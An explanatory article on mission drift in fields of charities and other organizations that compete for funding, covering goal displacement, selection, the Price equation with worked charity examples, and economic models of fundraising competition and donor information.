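# Does competition for funding favour growth over the mission? Judging and preventing drift among organizations that share a goal

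## What it means for a field of organizations to drift

Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization away from its founding purpose while it still claims to serve that purpose. The term comes mostly from writing about charities, where it usually describes a single charity that has shifted its money and attention to other things. The same concern arises with lenders to the poor, hospitals, research laboratories and companies that develop artificial intelligence. Most of these organizations have rivals that state much the same goal and seek money from the same donors, governments or investors. A group of such organizations can therefore drift even if no member changes what it does, because the members that do least for the goal may be the ones that grow.

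Suppose two charities deliver meals to housebound people in one city, and each raises $1 million a year. Northside spends 90 cents of each dollar on meals and 10 on fundraising. Southside spends 70 cents on meals and 30 on fundraising. Their kitchens are equally efficient. Together they put $1.6 million into meals, or 80 cents of each dollar given. Southside's appeals work well, and after some years it receives three-quarters of the $2 million donated each year. Neither charity has changed how it divides its money, yet meals now get $1.5 million, or 75 cents of each dollar.

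The average could fall by the same amount for other reasons. A new director at Northside might care more about a handsome headquarters than about meals, and cut the meals budget from 90 cents to 80. Or the old director, still committed to meals, might make the same cut because a large funder insists on detailed reports and a side programme. With both charities still at $1 million, the average would again be 75 cents. But the remedies would differ. Northside's board could replace the new director, and the old director could renegotiate the grant. Neither step would help in the original example, where donors' choices lowered the average while both directors carried on as before.

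An *autonomous organization* is one that sets its own course and controls its own budget, whether it is run by people or AI agents (software systems that carry out tasks on their own). Its *nominal mission* is its stated goal, which its rivals may share. A *field* is all the organizations that share a nominal mission and compete for the same resources. *Mission output* is what an organization achieves for the nominal mission, measured apart from its size. In this example, it is the meals that reach people who would otherwise go without, not income or the number of kitchens. *Growth* is an increase in budget, staff, copies or share of the field's resources. *Mission drift* is a lasting fall in mission output per unit of resources, in one organization or in a field, while the nominal mission stays the same.

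Southside's rising share of donations is an example of *selection*, in which a field changes because some organizations grow, survive or are copied more than others. Northside's smaller meals budget is an example of *internal change*, in which organizations alter their own conduct, whether because of a leader's aims or a funder's demands. Real fields usually show both at once, and the Price equation, a mathematical identity from evolutionary biology, divides the total change between them.

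Drift is defined in terms of output per dollar, so a field can drift while doing more good in total. If Southside's appeals had reached people who would otherwise have given nothing, it might have grown to $3 million while Northside kept its $1 million. The field would still spend only 75 cents of each dollar on meals, but its total spending on meals would be $3 million instead of $1.6 million.

### The conditions for selection

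Selection needs variation, heredity and differential propagation. The conditions come from biology, but nothing in them is specific to living things.

Variation means the members of the field differ in some trait that matters. If every meals charity spent 30 cents on fundraising, one could take over all the others without changing the average.

Heredity means that the trait lasts and that copies resemble their originals. Within one organization, habits and budgets carry over from year to year and spread to new branches as it grows. Between organizations, founders copy a model they have seen succeed, and staff who change employers take their methods with them. This copying is loose, since organizations have no genes and often no single parent. A founder may borrow a pay scale from one charity and an appeal letter from another. Copying among AI agents can be nearly exact, because an operator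 can copy one agent's prompt (the written instructions that steer it) into a new agent, including any mistakes.

Differential propagation means that organizations with the trait grow, survive or attract imitators at a different rate from those without it. Funders cause much of this difference, because renewing a grant keeps an organization and its habits going, while refusing one frees staff and clients for a rival. The difference in growth must be correlated with the trait. If donations were unrelated to how much a charity spent on fundraising, the field's average spending on it would change at random. Population geneticists call such random change "drift", which is a different sense of the word from the one used here.

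None of this by itself favours growth over the mission. If the city's donors could count the meals delivered and gave accordingly, the same process would shift money towards Northside and raise the field's average. The direction of drift depends on what funders can see and choose to reward, and economists try to predict it with models of fundraising.

### Goal displacement

In the older explanation, drift starts inside the organization. The sociologist Robert Michels came to this view through his disappointment with the German Social Democratic party. Tolbert and Hiatt recount that he joined the party as a student, held administrative posts in it for several years, and came to see its leaders as cynics who built an undemocratic machine while campaigning for equality.

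Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from the 1911 book *Political Parties*, described how this happens. The early leagues of Italian farm workers limited their leaders' power. A chief needed four-fifths of the votes, could not open wage talks without written authority signed by every member, and had to show the accounts to any member who asked. As a movement grew, the work required legal knowledge, public speaking and full-time attention. Salaried officials replaced the workmates who had served in their spare time, and the members had to settle for summary reports. The work also became a career. Of the 141 students at the German party's training school in 1910–11, 52 already had jobs in the labour movement, 49 found one right after the course, and 40 went back to manual labour, some of them resentful. Michels held that leaders' power rises in direct proportion to the size of the organization,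 so that a party founded to fight oligarchy develops an oligarchy itself.

In Michels's argument, growth causes the internal change, and would do so even in a party with no rivals. He called this a law but drew it largely from socialist parties and trade unions, for which rule by the members was part of the mission. An organization with a different mission, such as a charity that delivers meals, may still fulfil it when an entrenched clique is in charge.

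Robert Merton generalized the idea in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. He argued that officials who learn to follow rules for a purpose come to value the rules themselves. *Change Can Be Good*, Tremblay-Boire's study of Canadian charities, quotes Merton's definition of goal displacement as a "transference of the sentiments from the aims of the organization" to the details of conduct that the rules require. Goal displacement often happens in small steps that nobody intends.

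David Sills studied a different problem, that of an organization that achieves its goal. President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, in 1938 "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio, as quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*. The foundation paid for vaccine research, and the Salk vaccine followed. Sills's 1957 book *The Volunteers* examined the foundation's local chapters and the people who ran them. According to Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the case raised the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once the job is done. The foundation kept operating but changed its goal. A newspaper piece of the late 1950s, *Toward Greater Victories*, announced a broad attack on arthritis and birth defects and promised that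 polio patients would receive care for as long as they needed it.

On the definitions above, this was not mission drift, because the foundation openly restated its mission after largely achieving the old one. Its earlier growth is harder to classify. PBS's *Polio Crusade* recounts that by 1954 the foundation was receiving nearly half of all donations to health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were greater threats to public health. Each charity may have served its own cause faithfully, but donations still matched the strength of the charities' appeals more closely than the public health need.

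### Selection without intent

In economics, Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, tried to explain how markets could produce orderly results if firms cannot foresee the consequences of what they do. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only people still moving are on that road. If the petrol is moved to another road, the pattern of travel changes, although no traveller has changed route. Profit plays the same role for firms as petrol does for the travellers. Firms that make some profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms copy whatever the visible successes have in common, and an imperfect copy sometimes turns out to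 be a useful innovation.

One of Alchian's examples also applies to charities. Suppose that wages rise and every employer truthfully tells a researcher that the firm has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour. Similarly, even if every charity director in a survey honestly reported unchanged priorities, the field could still have drifted.

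The analogy is weaker when it comes to funding. A firm's customers pay for what they consume, so its profits are some evidence of the product's quality. Donors to a meals charity rarely eat the meals, so the charity's survival is evidence that it satisfies its funders, which may have little to do with its mission output.

Survival may also be due to luck, a possibility Alchian took seriously. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. We therefore can't infer skill from a business's having lasted a century without knowing how many businesses started. Nor can we infer what donors reward from a single dominant charity with a large fundraising department,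 unless we also count the charities that fundraised heavily and failed.

Sociologists built a research programme on a similar idea. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, Hannan and Freeman (1977) proposed selection as an alternative to the prevailing view that organizations adapt to their surroundings. They argued that because organizations' structures have strong inertia, researchers need to model competition within whole populations. In 1984 they added that selection can favour organizations that resist change, which would make inertia a result of selection as well as a condition for it. Early studies in this tradition, called organizational ecology, treated foundings and failures as the main source of change in a population. Later studies gave equal weight to changes that existing organizations make.

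The dispute matters in practice to funders. When organizations are rigid, a funder's preferences change the field mainly by determining which of them grow. When organizations are flexible, they all survive, but they start new programmes and rewrite their budgets to match those preferences. An observer who looks for only one of these effects will underestimate the funder's influence.

### Telling drift from sound adaptation

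Tremblay-Boire objects that calling a change of course "mission drift" prejudges it as a loss, and proposes "mission adaptation" for changes that serve the purpose better in new conditions. Tremblay-Boire still accepts that funders put pressure on charities. A charity that depends on one or two funders may take on programmes that suit them, which Tremblay-Boire calls programmatic drift. A charity with many funders may spend too much of its time on applications and reports, which is administrative drift. Strong competition for money makes both more likely. But charities can bargain over what funders measure, simplify their reporting, or narrow their work to a niche that no rival fills.

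To see whether these ideas were plausible, Tremblay-Boire surveyed 52 charities drawn at random from Canada's official register in 2011. Fifteen reported that a funder had tried to impose or modify an activity. Only three had complied, and one of those later changed back. Others had refused or negotiated a solution that suited both sides. Competition had a clearer effect. Six of the 22 charities that found money harder to get than five years earlier said they often or always had difficulty balancing the management of funding with their mission, compared with two of the 22 that found it no harder. The numbers are small, and charities have reason to describe themselves as steadfast, as Tremblay-Boire acknowledges. The survey also recorded how charities responded to pressure, which is evidence about internal change, but did not follow their income afterwards. If the charities that refused later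 lost funding to more compliant rivals, their refusal could itself have caused the field to drift.

In *We need to rethink the concept of “mission creep”* (2021), Vu Le, who writes the blog Nonprofit AF, defends broadening a mission from personal experience. Le once led an organization for the Vietnamese community in Seattle that began with academic programmes for young people. It added, in turn, programmes for younger children, youth employment, help for parents, and help for elders who wanted to vote. Colleagues warned that the mission was drifting. Le replies that community members had asked for each programme and could not get it elsewhere, because they did not trust other providers or those providers did not understand their culture. The essay also describes a change proposed by a funder rather than the community. The funder offered to support another of Le's organizations, which trained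 leaders of colour for many causes, if it would train them specifically to work on homelessness, the funder's priority at the time.

A change in the wording of an organization's mission doesn't show whether the organization has drifted. *The Influence of Organizational Characteristics, Environmental Factors and Changes on Nonprofit Missions* (Berlan, 2012) compared the descriptions of purpose that internationally active American nonprofits put in their yearly tax filings. In a preliminary sample of 48, 44 had made at least one substantial change over roughly a decade, for a total of 93 changes. It seems unlikely that nearly all of them had abandoned their purpose. An organization can also drift without changing its statement, by doing less of the work the statement describes.

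Who asked for the change is a better clue, but it can mislead. Tremblay-Boire imagines a foundation that urges a food bank to offer career counselling because unemployment sends people there. The foundation might be right. It helps to ask whether the organization would have wanted the programme without the money, and whether it kept the programme after the grant ended.

The strongest evidence is mission output before and after the change. If the food bank's counselling is sound adaptation, it should help some people find work, so that each dollar relieves more hunger, perhaps after a delay. If it is drift, hunger relief per dollar will fall and stay down while the food bank's income holds steady or rises. Where leaders have deliberately replaced the goal, as the polio foundation did, evaluators have to measure output against both the old and new goals and check whether anyone still needs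 the work that was dropped. Le's account describes what people asked for but doesn't report mission output before and after the change, so it is good evidence against automatically condemning breadth, but weaker evidence that any particular expansion was worth the money.

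## Measuring drift and splitting it into its causes

To judge a whole field, an evaluator needs every organization's mission output per dollar at two dates. The evaluator first defines the output and keeps the definition fixed, since changing it halfway through can look like drift. The evaluator then chooses a measure that an organization can't raise just by getting bigger, which for the meals charities means meals per dollar rather than the number of meals delivered. Finally, the evaluator lists every organization in the field at either date, including those that have since closed, and records what each one spent and achieved.

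Bookkeeping can make a charity appear to drift when it hasn't. A charity that receives a three-year grant in December seems to have done little with its income that year, so spending is a better base than income. A charity that had an unusually good first year will probably seem to decline afterwards, so it helps to average two or three years around each date. If food prices rise by a tenth, every charity delivers fewer meals per dollar without having changed its conduct. Spending should be adjusted for the prices that charities in the field pay.

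### Choosing a measure

Mission statements are easy to collect from tax filings, but Berlan found that organizations edit them often, which makes their wording a poor guide to drift. ProPublica found a notable increase in common terms for diversity, equity and inclusion in filings made between 2019 and 2025. Many organizations then removed these terms, according to Talking Points Memo's *Under Trump, More Than 1,000 Nonprofits Strip DEI Language From Tax Forms*. One of these organizations, the National Association of Community Health Centers, said that its mission had not changed and would not, though organizations have reason to say this.

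Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, compared charities' mission statements with what their managers said the charities did. In 1980 they sampled 326 public charities in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, interviewed the heads of 229, and returned about every four years until the mid-1990s. Coders recorded which of nine activities, such as health or housing, each mission statement named, and which of 13 groups it promised to serve. Interviewers asked managers what their organizations did before asking for the mission statement. The activities named in the statements predicted the ones managers reported in all seven categories that the researchers could compare, very well for recreation and culture but poorly for science.

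The researchers then tested whether funding changed missions. They expected charities that relied on donations to rewrite their statements more often than those that charged fees, and charities with more government money to change whom they served. Neither kind of funding predicted the statement four years later, after they controlled for the earlier statement. When they tested 17 activities and beneficiary groups separately, funding made a significant difference to only two. They concluded that, in their sample at least, "mission did not follow money." A charity's ties to other organizations were a better predictor. Charities tended to take up the activities and beneficiaries named by the organizations with which they exchanged information, staff or clients.

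This is good evidence against one route to drift, though the measure was coarse. A charity that halves its housing work but still mentions housing gets the same code as before. The study could also have missed changes that a grant caused for a year or two between interviews. By the end, 73 of the 229 charities had left the panel, so the analysis covers only the 155 that remained and had usable statements. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the organizations that survive may be the ones that stick to their missions. The study also tested only for change within charities, so it could not have detected selection.

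The overhead ratio is the share of a charity's spending that goes on administration and similar costs instead of programmes. The comparison of Northside and Southside used something close to this ratio, which worked only because their kitchens were equally efficient. Real charities differ in what they achieve with their programme money. NC State's *Study: Widely Used Nonprofit Efficiency Tool Doesn't Work* describes how Jason Coupet and Jessica Haynie tested the ratio on 666 local affiliates of Habitat for Humanity, which provides houses for low-income buyers. They compared each affiliate's spending with the number of houses it provided, using two standard techniques that estimate how far an organization falls short of the best achievable output. The two techniques largely agreed on which affiliates were efficient. Rankings by overhead ratio were negatively correlated with both, so a donor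 who relied on the ratio would have tended to choose the less efficient affiliates.

*Better Measuring the Efficiency of Nonprofits*, a study of housing nonprofits in the southeastern United States, explains that an administrator whose work is worth more than it costs raises both overhead and efficiency. The economics of fundraising gives further reasons to distrust cost ratios.

Counting houses gives a housing charity no credit for its other work. Tremblay-Boire describes a funder that rated its grantees on the affordable housing they developed. One grantee argued that minor repairs to existing homes would do more for its neighbourhood. If it was right, switching from repairs to building would have raised its score while lowering its mission output.

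Larger charities serve more clients, so an evaluator has to divide the number of clients by spending. A charity can still improve this figure by creaming, which means serving the easiest clients instead of the neediest. Studies of lenders to the poor often use average loan size as a sign of how poor the borrowers are, but this measure has problems too.

Cost per result is the measure closest to mission output, which is its inverse, results per dollar. It still misleads if the results would have happened anyway, or if some organizations work in harder conditions. Delivering a meal to a remote farmhouse, for example, costs more than delivering one to a block of flats. Investment also distorts the measure, since a charity that buys a kitchen this year will look wasteful until the kitchen opens. The evaluator can compare clients with similar people whom nobody served, group clients by how hard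 they are to serve, and allow time for investments to pay off. If two reasonable measures give conflicting results on whether the field has drifted, the evaluator should report that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

### The Price equation

Once the evaluator has the figures, they can apply the Price equation. George Price published it in 1970 to describe biological evolution, but the algebra works for anything with a size and a measurable trait.

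Let *s* be an organization's share of the field's spending at the first date, and *m* its mission output per dollar. The field's average, *M*, is the sum of *s* × *m* over all the organizations, which is the same as total output divided by total spending. A prime (′) marks values at the second date, and Σ means "add up over all organizations". The change in the average is

M′ − M = Σ s′m′ − Σ s m

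The derivation in Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, subtracts and adds the same quantity, Σ s′m, and regroups:

M′ − M = Σ (s′ − s) m + Σ s′ (m′ − m)

In the first sum only the shares change, and in the second only the organizations' output per dollar. Now let *w* be an organization's growth factor, its later spending divided by its earlier spending, and let *W* be the growth factor of the whole field. An organization that grows faster than the field gains share, so s′ = s × w/W. Putting this into both sums gives the usual form, in which Δ means "change in":

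ΔM = Cov(w, m)/W + E(w Δm)/W

E is an average weighted by starting budgets. Cov, the covariance, takes the difference between each organization's growth and the field's average, multiplies it by the same difference for output per dollar, and averages the results with the same weights. It is negative when organizations with low output per dollar tend to grow faster. The first term is selection, and the second is internal change. The second term includes *w* because a change inside an organization affects the field more if the organization has grown.

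Take three charities with equal budgets, none of which changes its conduct:

| Charity | Budget before | Output per dollar | Growth factor | Budget after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 120 | 70 | 84 |
| C | 100 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 160 | 50 | 80 |
| Field | 300 | 0.70 before, 0.668 after | 1.267 | 380 | 210 | 254 |

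Charity A's growth factor is 0.267 below the field's average and its output per dollar is 0.2 above, so the product is −0.053. B's output per dollar is average, so its product is zero. C's growth factor is 0.333 above average and its output per dollar is 0.2 below, so the product is −0.067. The average of the three products is −0.04, and dividing it by the average growth factor of 1.267 gives −0.032. This equals the fall from 0.70 to 0.668, so selection accounts for all of it.

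Now suppose each charity's output per dollar also falls by 0.05, perhaps because they all have to write longer reports. The second term becomes −0.05, and the field's average ends at 0.618. Selection accounts for about two-fifths of the total fall. Even if every board restored its charity's old practices, the average would recover only to 0.668, because C would still have the largest budget.

Frank stresses that the second term contains everything the selection term leaves out. For a charity, that could include a flood or a rent increase as well as a change of priorities. A large second term is a reason to look inside organizations, but it doesn't show that their leaders have lost interest in the mission.

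The equation follows from definitions, so it is true of any field, which is why some biologists consider it empty. Frank quotes critics who liken it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than your opponent. The criticism is fair if someone uses the equation to forecast, because it contains no theory of why funders prefer C and so can't predict what they will do next year. The equation is still useful for splitting past drift into its causes, just as company accounts are useful for finding out where the money went.

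### Why the average and the total can part ways

In the first version of the example, the average fell while total mission output rose from 210 to 254. *Foundations of ecological and evolutionary change* (Duthie and Luque, 2024) derives the Price equation from a formula for a population's total, and that formula shows why. In budget terms, the later total is the starting budget times the field's growth factor times the new average, or 300 × 1.267 × 0.668 = 254. The total rises whenever growth in spending more than offsets the fall in the average. Here growth of about 5% would have been enough, and spending grew by 27%.

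Suppose instead that the charities compete for a fixed sum. Donors still give 300 in total but divide it in the new proportions, so that A receives 79, B 95 and C 126. The average falls to 0.668, as before, but total output now falls from 210 to about 201. The selection term is the same in both cases because it depends only on shares, so it doesn't show whether C found new donors or took A's.

Even when the field's budget has grown, the evaluator needs to ask where the money would otherwise have gone. In the growing field, an extra 80 of spending produced an extra 44 units of output. If C and B raised the 80 from people who would otherwise have kept their money, the mission gained 44 units. But if the same donors would have given the 80 to A, and A could have used it as well as its existing budget, it would have produced 72 units. The field would then have lost 28 units, and no organization's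 accounts would show the loss. If the money would otherwise have gone to charities outside the field, housebound people gained at the expense of some other cause. Budget records alone can't show which of these happened, but records of individual donors may show whether those who began giving to C reduced their other gifts.

### Closures and newcomers

The simple form of the equation compares the same organizations at both dates. Suppose instead that A closes, B and C grow as before, and a newcomer, D, enters with a budget of 100 and an output per dollar of 0.6. The field now spends 380 and produces 224, so its average output per dollar has fallen from 0.70 to 0.589. An evaluator who looked only at the survivors, B and C, would see their combined average fall from 0.600 to 0.586 and conclude that little had happened.

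Economists who study productivity have dealt with this problem by adding two terms. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, gives the extended form, which in the notation used here is

ΔM = Σ (s′ − s)(m − M) + Σ s′Δm + Σ s′(m′ − M) − Σ s(m − M)

The first two sums cover organizations present at both dates and measure selection and internal change, as before. The third covers newcomers and the fourth covers organizations that left. In the example, selection between B and C contributes −0.018, internal change 0, D's arrival −0.026 and A's closure −0.067. More than half of the drift comes from A's closure, which doesn't appear in the survivors' records.

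The entry term depends on the benchmark. D counts against the field because its output per dollar is below the old average of 0.70, but it is above the survivors' later average, so the field would have ended slightly worse without D. Holm notes that comparing newcomers with the organizations that left may be more reasonable, although most studies use the old average. For mergers, Frank's definitions allow the evaluator to divide the merged organization between its parents. *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, 2009) offers a version that allows any pattern of links between earlier and later members and can represent migrants.

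Holm applied the equation to private firms in Denmark, using value added per full-time worker as the trait and employment as the measure of size. Productivity rose by 22.6% between 2000 and 2010. Workers moving to more productive firms in the same industry contributed 4.9 percentage points of this rise, and movement between industries contributed 3.3. Changes inside firms contributed 6.9, new firms 6.3 and closures 1.2. Selection raised the average here, whereas it lowers the average in the example of the three charities.

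Holm's results depended on the length of the interval. When he compared 2000 with 2008, selection among firms accounted for 4.8 points of a 16.8-point rise, and changes inside firms for 4.9. When he split the same period into single years and added up the eight results, selection came to 17.2 and internal change to −3.7. One reason is that a firm's productivity in 2000 is a poor guide to its growth several years later, when its productivity may have changed. The contribution of newcomers also switched sign, from 4.9 to −1.1. Many weak newcomers open and close within a long interval, so a comparison of its two ends counts only those that lasted. Holm suggests that researchers should arguably not compare results from intervals of different lengths. A funder who wants to know which of two fields has drifted more should therefore use the same dates for both.

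Holm also found that mixing different kinds of work can hide selection. During the 1990s, Danish employment moved from manufacturing to services, where value added per worker is usually lower. When Holm treated all firms as one population, this shift made selection among firms look weaker than it was. Similarly, if donors fund more rural meals, the charity field's average efficiency will fall even if donors pick the most efficient charity in every district. Comparing charities within each district and then measuring the shift between districts keeps the two effects separate.

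Holm left out firms with fewer than eight full-time workers, so a firm that grew to eight counted as a newcomer and one that shrank below eight counted as a closure. A charity register that omits small organizations would create the same false entries and exits.

### Reading the terms as causes

A negative selection term shows that organizations with low mission output per dollar grew faster, but not that funders rewarded them for it. Suppose C works in a rich city. High wages there would lower its output per dollar and generous donors would raise its income, even if no donor cared how it spent the money. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, make this point about biology, where a trait and reproductive success may both result from some third factor. Comparing charities within the same city would rule out differences between cities as the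 explanation.

Selection can be important even when the correlation between a trait and growth is weak. For Danish firms between 2007 and 2010, Holm found a correlation of 0.03 between productivity and later growth. Yet selection among firms accounted for 83% of the change in average productivity, because firms differed so widely in productivity that even a slight tendency for more productive firms to grow changed the average substantially.

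Okasha and Otsuka raise a second, less familiar problem: the effects of the two causes may not add up to the total change. In the example of the three charities, if only C changes its conduct and its output per dollar falls by 0.15, the field's average falls by 0.095. If C had not changed, the average would have fallen by 0.032, so C's change made a difference of 0.063. If C had changed but all three charities had grown at the same rate, the average would have fallen by 0.05, so unequal growth made a difference of 0.045. These differences add up to 0.108, more than the actual fall of 0.095. C's decline did extra damage because C was growing, and the sum counts that extra damage twice. The standard Price equation includes it in internal change, while some economists report it as a separate term.

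The calculation also assumes that C's output per dollar would have fallen by the same amount if C had grown more slowly. Okasha and Otsuka consider the equivalent assumption realistic in biology, because an organism's number of offspring doesn't alter the genes it carries. The assumption is much less safe for organizations. Michels thought that growth itself changed a party's conduct, and a charity that expands by 60% may lose control of its kitchens. Funders' decisions to make C grow would then have caused some of the change that the equation treats as internal. Growth can also raise output per dollar, if a larger kitchen produces cheaper meals.

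Philosophers still disagree about how far causal analysis of the equation can go. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that hidden common causes may make the separate effects impossible to estimate, and that Okasha and Otsuka set this difficulty aside for simplicity. A funder can address the problem most directly by looking for a rule change unrelated to the charities' own conduct. If one of two similar cities starts awarding grants by meals per dollar and the other doesn't, any difference in how their charities then grow is better evidence of how funders' choices affect growth than a covariance from either city alone.

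## Predicting what funders reward

Forecasting drift, unlike measuring it, requires a theory of how donors choose charities and how charities respond. Economists have built several models of this, in which the effect of competition on mission output per dollar depends mostly on what donors know, whether appeals bring in new money, and how much it costs to start a new charity.

### Charities that have to ask

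Rose-Ackerman (1982), in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, modelled donors who learn of a charity only when its brochure arrives. Charities differ in "ideology", her term for the outlook or approach that attracts some donors and repels others. Each manager sticks to one ideology and tries to raise as much money as possible after fundraising costs, and nobody in the model values fundraising for its own sake.

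Let *m* be the population, *a* the share of it that receives the charity's brochure, *v* the cost of one brochure, and x(a) the average gift from the people who receive one. The charity's net revenue is

R = a·m·(x(a) − v)

The charity writes to the likeliest givers first, so the average gift falls as it writes to more people. Its fundraising share, w = v/x, is the fraction of receipts spent on brochures. The manager keeps sending brochures until the last one brings in only what it cost, at which point w = 1 + η. Here η is the percentage change in the average gift when *a* rises by 1%, and is zero or negative. If the average gift barely falls as the mailing list grows, the manager has reason to keep sending brochures until they use up nearly all the receipts.

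In an example from the paper's appendix, gifts fall in a straight line from the most generous person to the least generous, who gives nothing. Suppose a brochure costs $1 and the population is 100,000. The table shows the manager's best choice as rivals' brochures reach the same homes and reduce what people will give to this charity.

| Largest gift | Share of people asked | Average gift | Fundraising share | Left for services |
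|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 90% | $5.50 | 18% | $405,000 |
| $2.00 | 50% | $1.50 | 67% | $25,000 |
| $1.25 | 20% | $1.13 | 89% | $2,500 |

Under *free entry*, new organizations join until joining no longer pays. A founder will start a charity if it can clear even $2,500, though its brochures will reduce the gifts that other charities receive. Entry stops only when the average gift has fallen to the price of a brochure, so the fundraising share is close to one. In an ordinary market, competition that eliminates profit is a sign of efficiency, but here the money it eliminates would have funded the mission. The total left for services peaks at some number of charities, and entry continues past that point because founders ignore the losses they impose on existing charities. Rose-Ackerman compares them to drivers who join a crowded road and consider only their own delay.

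In Price equation terms, this drift comes from change within existing charities and from newcomers. Existing charities spend more of each dollar on fundraising because each appeal brings in less, and new charities start out spending a large share on fundraising. The drift can occur without selection among existing charities or a leader who cares about growth.

Publishing fundraising ratios is not enough to prevent this when starting a charity is cheap, even if donors dislike fundraising. Rose-Ackerman modelled donors who see each charity's fundraising share from the previous year and favour charities with low shares. Selection then works against heavy fundraisers, but the field can become unstable, because a charity that loses gifts reports a higher share the next year and loses more, while a successful rival reports a lower share and gains more. The outcome also depends on what donors assume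 about a newcomer with no record. If they assume its share will be high, they protect existing charities, and entry can stop while those charities still have money for services. If they assume its share will be average, entry continues and the share of the last charity to enter still approaches one, although some established charities may keep lower shares.

Donors in this version also wrongly treat the average share as the share of their own gift. If a charity has already decided how many brochures to send, an extra gift goes entirely to services. If the gift does pay for more brochures, those may raise money too. Suppose a donor gives Southside $100, of which it spends $30 on brochures at $1 each and $70 on meals. If each brochure raises $2 that people would otherwise have spent on themselves, the brochures bring in another $60, of which $42 goes on meals, so the gift produces $112 of meals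 in total. But if the brochures only attract people who would have given to an equally good charity, the donor should count just the $70. The fundraising ratio is the same in both cases, which is another reason to distrust it as a measure of mission output.

Rose-Ackerman did not expect real fundraising shares to be near one, because few people want to found a charity and donors are loyal to the ones they know. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of change. Mission output per dollar should fall if founding a charity and reaching donors become much cheaper. But barriers to entry also deprive donors with unusual views of a charity they would like.

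### Dividing the pool or enlarging it

Aldashev and Verdier (2010), in *Goodwill bazaar*, modelled development charities that divide their time between projects and fundraising. When total giving is fixed, each charity fundraises more as the number of rivals rises. A simpler example than their model shows why. Suppose each charity's share of donations equals its share of all the time charities spend on fundraising, and its output is its donations multiplied by the fraction of its time left for projects. A charity with no rivals needs to spend hardly any time on fundraising. With two charities, each does best by spending a third of its time on it. With five, each spends 44%, and the figure approaches half as more join. Donors give the same amount throughout, but the charities' combined output falls to two-thirds of what a single charity would achieve when there are two, and to 56% when there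 are five.

The prediction reverses when one charity's fundraising brings new donors to the others. If a campaign persuades people to care about famine, rival charities receive some of the gifts, so each charity can leave part of the fundraising to others. In this version of Aldashev and Verdier's model, each charity fundraises less as the number of charities rises. Free entry also produces fewer charities than would be best for donors and beneficiaries, because founders ignore the gifts their campaigns would bring to other charities. With a fixed pool of donations, free entry can produce too many charities or too few, depending on how efficient fundraising is. An earlier version, *NGO Competition and the Markets for Development Donations*, found that it usually produces too many.

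Aldashev and Verdier also considered managers who can divert donations to private use. The model then has more than one equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. Charities divert a large part of their funds in one equilibrium and nothing in another. In the earlier version, this happens for a certain range of what founders could earn elsewhere. Two fields with the same donors and rules could therefore behave very differently, and a funder who finds no diversion in one field can't conclude that the incentives there prevent it.

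Competition also affects which problems charities work on. *Samaritan Bundles* (Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, 2020) models donors who are willing to give to certain issues but need an appeal to "awaken" them. A charity can join its rivals on one issue, where their appeals also inform its own donors, or specialize in another and face less competition. An earlier version models a simpler choice between competing in the larger donation market and having the smaller one to oneself. If two charities would each end up with $500,000 by working on a popular cause, but either would raise only $400,000 by working alone on a neglected one, both will choose the popular cause.

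In the 2020 model, charities are more likely to cluster on the same issue when many donors care about several issues and when fundraising is efficient. Clustering can be useful because these charities help to inform one another's donors. Aldashev and colleagues found it wasteful when fundraising costs are intermediate and donors are strongly motivated. VoxDev's *How does funding influence sectoral and geographic spread of NGOs?* gives child sponsorship and microcredit as examples of popular work, and calls neglected work, such as rehabilitation, "Cinderella projects". A charity for poor people that moved from rehabilitation to child sponsorship would have drifted only if sponsorship achieved less per dollar, and the popularity of sponsorship doesn't show whether it did.

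### Informed donors and the quality of charities

The models so far barely cover donors who can tell a good charity from a bad one. Krasteva and Yildirim (2015), in *Information, Competition, and the Quality of Charities*, divided donors into *informed donors*, who learn the quality of the rival charities before giving and choose the best, and others who give to a charity at random. All charities start out identical, and each wants to maximize the money left for its programme.

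A charity pays *k* to set up and then chooses a quality *q*, such as better planning or staff training, which costs a further *q*. Each donor has one unit of money to divide between private spending and a gift. A donor who expects quality *q* gives

g(q) = q^r / (1 + q^r)

where *r*, which is greater than 1, measures how readily donors substitute giving for private spending. Let *I* be the number of informed donors, *U* the number of uninformed donors, *n* the number of charities, and *G* the gift of each uninformed donor. The charity with the highest quality nets I·g(q) + (U/n)·G − q − k. The others get nothing from informed donors, so each nets (U/n)·G − q − k.

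With free entry, new charities enter until each one's share of the uninformed gifts just covers the setup cost, (U/n)·G = k, because a charity can always collect that share while spending nothing on quality. The share and the setup cost then cancel, so the best charity nets I·g(q) − q and every other charity nets −q.

No charity can settle on a predictable quality. If its rivals all chose the same level, it could spend slightly more and win every informed donor. In equilibrium each charity therefore chooses at random, and every quality it might choose must give the same expected net revenue, which free entry has reduced to zero. Let F(q) be the probability that a charity's quality is *q* or lower. The probability of beating all n − 1 rivals is F(q) multiplied by itself n − 1 times, so

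F(q)^(n−1) · I·g(q) − q = 0

Substituting for g(q) and solving gives

F(q) = [(q + q^(1−r)) / I]^(1/(n−1))

The equation describes the wide variation in quality that donors would see among similar charities, even though real directors don't choose quality at random.

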